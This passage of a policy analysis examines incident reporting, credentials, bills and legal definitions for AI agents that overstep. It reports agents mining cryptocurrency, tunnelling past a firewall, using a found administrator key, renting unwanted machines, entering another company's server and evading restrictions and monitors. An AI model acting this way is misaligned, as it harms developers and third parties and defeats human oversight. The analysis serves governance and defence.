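| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Case A: mining on allotted machines | Case D: entering another company's server |
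|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | No report | The other company reports, if it is listed and the incident is material |
| NIS2 | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | No report | The other company reports, if NIS2 covers it and the incident is significant |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Two to 15 days after the supplier learns its model was involved, depending on the harm | No report | The model's supplier reports, if the harm is serious |
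| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No report, unless the agent also deceives its developer in a way that shows catastrophic risk | The model's developer reports, if there is injury, catastrophe or the same kind of deception |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | As in California | As in California |

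None of these deadlines starts when the agent misbehaves. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police in late September and told the police in early October. If a 15-day rule like California's had covered the tip, Anthropic might have met the deadline even though the tip was more than eleven weeks old.

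### The customers in case C

Data protection law may matter more than any of these rules when an agent finds an administrator's key and uses it to open customer records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a personal data breach includes "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data. The developer must tell the regulator about a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the records never left the developer's account, the developer might reasonably decide that nobody was at risk.

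California's breach notification law requires notice after an "unauthorized acquisition" of personal information, but it exempts good-faith acquisition by "an employee or agent" for the business's own purposes. Legislators meant a human or corporate agent, and it is doubtful that software can act in good faith. Still, if an AI agent read personal information while trying to finish its assigned task, its developer could argue that this was much like an employee opening the wrong file.

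### Would the ROME team have had to report?

Alibaba probably wouldn't have had to tell anyone, even if all these rules had applied. Its shares trade in New York, but foreign companies generally have to tell the SEC about a material incident only if they disclose it, or must disclose it, somewhere else. Even a $1 million loss would have been less than 0.001% of Alibaba's revenue, which was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025.

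If ROME itself did the mining, it was also too small for the AI laws. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. ROME uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, and Alibaba trained the underlying model on about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ operations

That is about a fifteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. A larger model wouldn't have changed the answer much, because the mining injured nobody and did no known damage outside Alibaba.

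China's incident reporting rules took effect on November 1, 2025, possibly after the mining. They require network operators to report incidents above a set severity, and one threshold is a direct loss of five million yuan (roughly $700,000). Nothing published suggests that the mining cost that much.

The public learned about ROME from a passage in a technical paper mostly about training agents. The team could have left the passage out, and no regulator would have had reason to ask for it.

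### What the Senate heard about reporting

According to 葉, Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, that current law doesn't require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or a hostile power exploits them. California's law is a partial exception that applies only if somebody is hurt, and the SEC rule might cover a listed company. Ohm's point is sound for most incidents, but he was talking about attacks on models. The reporting gap is wider for an agent that oversteps inside its developer's account, where there may be no attacker or outside victim.

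Senator Andy Kim worried that many agent incidents may never become public. Roll Call reports that Senator Ashley Moody asked the witnesses about legislative options for incident reporting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, made the broadest proposal. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. Disclosure could reveal cases A to C if the developer had logged them as incidents.

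### Did the White House create a duty?

The executive order that President Trump signed the day before the hearing was about terminology. It replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

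On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board reviews. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed on five deadlines (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These cover safety teams, auditors, technical controls and board meetings, but not incident reports.

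The administration went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, but the form failed to load. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies must disclose such incidents and fix the harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

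This statement probably didn't create a legal duty. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, although one of its leaders, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

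Companies may comply anyway. Michael has threatened export controls on AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat is credible because the government has used such controls before. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government placed them on two Anthropic models and lifted them around the end of June.

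The federal text most relevant to misuse inside an account is voluntary guidance that three agencies published on October 16. According to Hoefer, an event is a "control incident" under the guidance if an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take, and the action undermines the operator's rules or safeguards for confining the agent to its task or keeping humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

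Case C fits this definition well because the agent gets around the limits of its role. Case D fits if the developer had tried to confine the agent. Case A is less certain. Nobody told the agent to mine, but the mining compromised a policy or control only if the developer had one against it. A developer that sets fewer limits may therefore have fewer control incidents to report. ROME's tunnel is a stronger candidate than its mining because the tunnel weakened the firewall's protection. The definition excludes events caused mainly by an adversary, such as someone who plants instructions for the agent to read. The ROME team didn't report ruling out that kind of cause.

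### How much reporting would be too much?

A duty to report every stray action would produce an enormous number of reports. Anthropic's monitors found Claude Mythos Preview getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million responses a day, which is an invented figure, and the rate is exactly 0.01%:

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 reports a day

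An official reading those reports could easily miss the one about a break-in. By contrast, Anthropic's searches of its cybersecurity evaluations found only four incidents in which Claude entered an outside organization's systems. Engineers would also have to investigate each incident and write it up, which would take time away from fixing the controls.

Legal risk can also make it difficult for developers to report candidly. A useful report explains what failed and what the engineers knew, and Hoefer warns that this information would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Liu reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face incident, under California's computer access law. The group wants an injunction, not damages, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

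US pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. California keeps reports under SB 53 out of public records, but that doesn't protect a company from being sued over what happened.

Several proposals try to separate serious incidents from minor ones. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority about a "qualifying" incident. Deciding what qualifies is difficult. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), AI companies already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities,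 and threats involving unauthorized access to their models or manipulation of them. An agent that wastes its own developer's processors doesn't clearly belong in any of these three categories.

The federal guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. The think tank GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover them too. That would help officials notice a weakness before it causes harm, but it would also increase the number of reports.

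In Congress, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary reporting system, while the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, 2026). In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent testing failures on faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following long-standing cybersecurity standards. Thallam also suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime.

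One compromise would require developers to report promptly when an agent enters someone else's system or defeats a control meant to contain it, and to submit a periodic count of everything else. For a related purpose, California already requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Under the compromise, cases C and D would need prompt reports, while A and B would appear only in the count. The ROME team would have had to report the tunnel promptly if it defeated a control meant to contain the agent, but could have left the mining for the next count.

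## Could permission for agents be defined more exactly?

Developers could give agents much narrower permission than most do now. That would prevent most of the harm in case B, where an agent rents 40 unwanted machines, and in case C, where it opens customer records with an administrator's key it found. It would help less in case A, because an agent that is allowed to run programs on a machine can mine cryptocurrency there without requesting anything new. Other proposals are to record an agent's limits in a form the law recognizes, give companies new duties, or require cloud providers to watch for misuse.

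### A credential for one agent and one task

Agents often work with someone else's credentials. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, describes people sharing their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent took an action. NIST would give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

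Suppose an engineer wants an agent to test some new training code. The agent needs to read one dataset and rent one machine for two hours. With delegated credentials, this could work as follows:

1. The agent starts. Identity software checks which program is running and gives it an identity separate from the engineer's.
2. The engineer approves the task. An authorization server checks that the engineer may read the dataset and rent the machine, since the agent shouldn't get permission that the engineer lacks.
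3. The server issues a token, a digitally signed record of both identities and the limits, which are one dataset, one machine, $100 and two hours.
4. The agent sends the token to the cloud provider with its order, and proves that it holds a secret key matching the token.
5. The provider's software checks the signature, the key and the limits, starts the machine and logs both identities.
6. The agent orders a second machine, and the request fails.

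Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving apps limited access to people's accounts, covers the tokens that grant access, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows finer limits. Ordinary cloud permissions generally don't enforce a spending limit such as $100, so the provider's software would still have to do that.

In case B, the limit on machines matters much more than the two-hour expiry. Without the limit, the agent could order all 40 machines in the first minute, and they would keep running after the token expired. The developer would still owe $124,000 on Monday. Short-lived credentials only restrict when an agent can give orders, so each machine also needs its own shutdown time.

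Case C depends on a key that works for anyone who holds it. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, and that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The proof in step 4 makes a copied token useless without the matching secret key. If the developer had replaced its administrator's key with tokens of this kind, the agent couldn't have used what it found, unless somebody had also left the secret key in the file. NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

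The main difficulty is deciding what to put in the token. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. If a developer grants too little access, the agent can't finish some tasks within its limits, and agents often overstep when that happens. If tighter tokens raised the share of tasks that can't be finished within the limits from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and the agent tried to overstep in 30% of them, attempts would rise from three to 30 in every 10,000 tasks. More of those attempts would fail, but the developer would be relying heavily on its other defenses.

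Recommendations also differ on how long an agent's identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a short-lived identity tied to the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. SpruceID, an identity software company, told NIST that the identity should persist and only the permissions should be temporary. A lasting identity makes it easier to investigate an incident discovered months later, as one of Anthropic's was. Short-lived identities could work just as well if the developer keeps good records of which agent had which identity.

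NIST's project is at an early stage. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and NIST continued its series of posts in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST is still collecting comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from its cybersecurity center, NCCoE. It plans to produce a practical guide for organizations that run agents on their own systems, which suits cases A to C. The project won't initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it offers less to the company whose server the agent enters in case D.

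### Asking a person first

A developer could require human approval for steps that are expensive or hard to reverse. If the approval check had been outside the agent, it would have helped Replit's customer, whose written instruction didn't stop the agent.

NIST objects that if an agent asks for permission too often, people start clicking "allow" without reading the request, a problem known as consent fatigue. Criminals already exploit this habit by sending login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. NIST mentions one possible answer, approved "flight plans", in which a person reviews the agent's planned actions together instead of one at a time.

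Deciding which steps need approval is also hard. Deleting a database and renting 40 machines obviously do. Opening a file looks harmless and changes nothing, but if the agent in case C copies customer records somewhere else, the developer can't undo the disclosure.

### Why a list of permitted actions can't express a purpose

An access rule takes some facts about a request and returns yes or no:

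decision = rule(who is asking, what action, on which resource, under what conditions)

If two requests match on all four inputs, the rule has to produce the same result for both. In case A, the training and mining requests match. In each, the same agent asks the same machine to run a program on the same processors at a permitted hour. They differ only in what the program is for, which isn't one of the inputs.

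The developer could let the agent run only programs on an approved list, but this would block most of a programming agent's work, which is writing and running new programs. The agent could also get around the list by putting the mining code inside an approved training script.

Network limits work better here. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, recommends a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible. Mining software has to communicate with a cryptocurrency network to earn anything, so a list that leaves out such addresses would stop case A in practice. It would also have blocked ROME's tunnel to an outside machine, and would make case D much harder. But this works because mining, unusually, needs an outside connection. The list restricts where an agent can connect, whatever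 the agent's purpose, so it wouldn't stop the agent from wasting the same processors on a long, pointless calculation.

Permission could also depend on the purpose of an action. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but the agent would then be supplying the information used to judge it. The Anthropic monitors that relied on Claude's own reasoning missed its malicious software package for this reason. A separate model could compare each command with the original task, which would probably catch plain mining. It would be less reliable when an agent rents a second machine because the first is slow, a case people might also disagree about.

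One reader's comment under NIST's post puts it neatly: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

### Writing an agent's limits into a legal record

Blycha and colleagues propose an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture". Each agent would have an entry in an independent registry, tied to at least one identified person or company. The entry would link to a machine-readable legal document containing the agent's limits, and software would check the agent's acts against that document as the agent ran. The document could also account for the laws in force at the time of each act. Revoking the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch".

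For case B, the document could limit the agent to one extra machine. For case C, it could forbid the agent to use any credential it hadn't been issued. The developer could enforce both limits with ordinary tokens, but the legal document would also be evidence of the intended scope. That evidence could help the developer against an insurer whose policy covers use "in an unauthorized manner", or against a supplier that had promised its agent would stay within the registered limits.

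A registered limit might also affect criminal law. *Van Buren* left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits. If software checks requests against a contract clause and refuses those that violate it, the barrier is technical as well as written, and a person who got around it would look much more like a hacker. This is an inference, since no court has considered such a system.

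The proposal is weaker in case A because somebody still has to translate "use these processors only for training" into a check. The architecture includes fixed rules and a more flexible assessment of meaning, but that assessment has the same difficulty as any other attempt to judge purpose. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among its limits and treat testing it in practice as an open question.

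A more basic objection is that the registry is mostly unnecessary in cases A to C, because it would identify the company responsible for the agent, and everyone already knows that is the developer. It could be more useful in case D. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it announced the intrusion, and it might have learned this from a registered identity. But an agent that enters a system with other people's credentials has no particular reason to present its own registration.

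### Delegation rights

Other proposals start with the person who lets an agent use an account. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use their existing privileges. The authority is revocable and limited in scope, and the agent acts as the account holder's representative, not as a new account holder.

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare who should control this right. If platforms can block any agent, users and agent companies have less reason to invest in useful automation, because a platform might block it after they have paid for it. If users have complete control, agent companies may spend too little on safety, since other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu prefer a rule under which platforms must accept agents that meet a certified standard but can refuse others. Their simulations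 illustrate the model and don't estimate what would happen on a real platform.

Pattison and colleagues similarly argue that anyone allowed to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent. They would let platforms restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available.

Delegation rights would make little difference when an agent misuses its own developer's account. An agent can't have more permission than the account holder, but in cases A to C the account holder may run any program, rent 40 machines and open every record. The agent therefore stays within that limit while doing all the things nobody wanted. In case D, the limit works as intended, because the developer has no permission to enter the other company's server and so can't delegate any.

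A certified standard could still help if it required agents to keep to a recorded task or spending limit. But the benefit would come from the limit, which a developer can set for its own agent without any new right.

### What the three bills would do

Members of Congress introduced all three of the bills discussed here between July and September 2026.

| Bill | What it would require | Does it cover misuse inside a developer's own account? | Status |
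|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST standards for finding, monitoring and cutting off agents, backed by federal purchasing rules | Yes, though the standards would be voluntary for most companies | Introduced in the House in September |
| AI AGENT Act, S. 5051 | Access for consumers' agents to large platforms, and duties for those agents | No, it protects consumers whose agents misuse their accounts | Before the Senate Commerce Committee |
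| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | The ability to shut down the largest AI systems, and government power to order it | Possibly, if it happens outside testing | In a House committee |

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, describes standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built them, detecting those that go outside their "approved limits" and revoking their access. An organization could apply these standards inside its own network, even if no one else was at risk. NIST would have a year to write them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

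An inventory wouldn't have helped the ROME team, who knew they were running an agent. Monitoring might have, but software can detect an agent outside its approved limits only if somebody has specified those limits. The bill would therefore be most useful if NIST explained how to write them. Under the bill, the developer would still bear the loss if the limits failed.

The June draft of U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* contains the most direct legal version of intended scope. It would bar a consumer's agent from acting in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". Terms of service couldn't remove this duty. An agent that rented 40 machines when its user wanted one would plainly breach it, even if the agent had a valid credential.

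But that duty applies to agents on consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. A business cloud service is unlikely to qualify, and the developer in case B isn't a consumer who needs protection from its supplier. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an authenticated agent acts without authorization, such as when a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent makes a much more expensive booking than the user expected. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that some of the technical arrangements the draft depends on don't exist yet.

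The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover some misuse with no outside victim. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Mining cryptocurrency instead of training fits this definition well. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to shutting the system down, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

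The bill applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others, and only to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. ROME would be far too small. The rough estimate for ROME and its underlying model was 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If one processor performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $6.25 an hour (an eighth of the $50 assumed for each machine in the four cases), the cost is

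6.5 × 10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $6.25 ≈ $2.8 million

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. That intrusion began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could answer that agents inside another company's systems have left the test. That seems the more sensible reading, but the bill's wording doesn't make it clear.

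A shutdown switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it. In cases A and B, the developer could have stopped the agent at any time, but nobody knew what it was doing. Even an alert may not be enough, as OpenAI's response in June showed.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in August 2026 that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Axios noted in September that AI bills had made little progress in Congress. The separate Hawley–Murphy bill ties liability to hacking, so it mainly concerns harm to others.

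### Should cloud providers have to step in?

None of these bills would require a cloud provider to monitor the machines it rents out. The ROME case is a good argument for at least a modest duty to do so, because Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the suspicious traffic before the engineers knew of a problem. AWS already offers a service that checks network records for signs of mining, and Google offers one that scans the memory of running machines. A law could require providers to turn on basic detection for every customer and pass on any warning promptly.

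Requiring providers to stop the activity would be riskier, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose a provider runs a million machines, and 100 of them are mining without the customer's knowledge. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce

95 correct alerts + about 1,000 false ones

Fewer than one alert in ten would be right. These figures are invented, but they show why a warning is safer than an automatic shutdown when unwanted mining is rare. The customer can check its own logs in minutes, while a mistaken suspension could take its whole business offline. In Case D, another company may be under attack while the provider waits for an answer, so a duty to cut off the offending machine after a credible complaint would be easier to justify.

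Privacy is another reason to keep the duty narrow. A provider can compare network addresses with a list of known mining services without learning much about its customer's work. Scanning a machine's memory is more intrusive because it may hold medical records or an unreleased AI model. To recognize case C, the provider would need to know which records the developer wanted its agent to open, and most customers would not want to share that. The EU's Digital Services Act already prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store.

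US law on child sexual abuse material offers a possible compromise. Online providers must report such material when they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. A similar rule for agents would require a provider to tell its customer about misuse it had discovered. This rule would also give providers a reason not to look, so it would work better if they were required to do a small amount of detection.

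The provider's incentives are worst in case B, where it earns $124,000 from the agent's mistake. A law could require it to offer a spending limit that stops the machines, and to cover any charges above it. The EU did something similar in 2010, after travelers came home to enormous data bills. Mobile operators had to cut off roaming data at €50 a month unless the customer chose otherwise.

If the developer had set a $5,000 limit for extra machines, the agent would have reached it in two and a half hours at $2,000 an hour. A provider that let the machines run all weekend would lose the other $119,000, which would push it to update its billing data faster. But a sudden shutdown can destroy days of unfinished training or take down a website on its busiest day. Customers could exclude essential machines from the limit, but a careless customer might also exclude the ones its agent can rent.

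### Should "unauthorized" have a wider legal meaning?

Some people would rather change the law's definition than rely on access controls. Employers such as NRA Group want their computer policies to count under the CFAA. In 2015 the Obama administration asked Congress to cover people who use their access for a purpose they know the computer's owner hasn't authorized. The proposal would have covered only government computers, information worth more than $5,000 and conduct that furthered a serious crime. Congress didn't adopt it.

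The argument for a wider meaning of "unauthorized" is that the CFAA protects an owner less against a trusted person who knowingly abuses a broad role than against an outsider who guesses a password, even though the trusted person may do more damage.

Opponents cite the case of Lori Drew, in which prosecutors treated broken terms as hacking. In 2008 a jury convicted her of misdemeanors under the CFAA for helping create a false MySpace profile, which broke the site's terms. The profile was used to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. The judge threw out the convictions the next year because a crime defined by a website's terms would be too vague. Drew's conduct was cruel, but the same theory would have covered anyone who lied about their age online. A 2022 Justice Department policy rules out charges based only on such breaches, though a later administration could change it.

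AI assistants would make a broad definition of "unauthorized" more dangerous for ordinary people. Pattison and colleagues list Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* among the companies whose terms restrict automated access. If breaking those terms were hacking, someone could commit a crime by asking an assistant to compare prices, even though they are allowed to compare them by hand.

A wider definition also wouldn't cover the cases that prompt calls for one. The 2015 proposal required the accused to know that the purpose was unauthorized, and when an agent starts mining cryptocurrency or renting machines unprompted, nobody at the developer knows it is happening. The change would mostly affect people who deliberately misuse their access, whom prosecutors can already charge with other offenses.

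When the victim is someone other than the agent's developer, a civil claim may be a better fit than a broader criminal law. Trespass to chattels covers interference with another person's belongings, including computers. Pattison and colleagues cite *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), where a court stopped a company whose software accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over mass emails because they hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's computers. An agent that took a quarter of another company's processors would come much closer to that kind of impairment, though one that quietly copied a few files might not.

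Rules with milder consequences can use a broader definition. Under the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, an agent can cause a "control incident" by compromising "explicit or implicit policies", so case A arguably counts even if the developer never banned mining in writing. The agencies also give unauthorized financial transactions as an example, which is close to case B. A vague boundary is tolerable in this guidance because a mistake leads to an unnecessary investigation or report, whereas under the CFAA it could send someone to prison.
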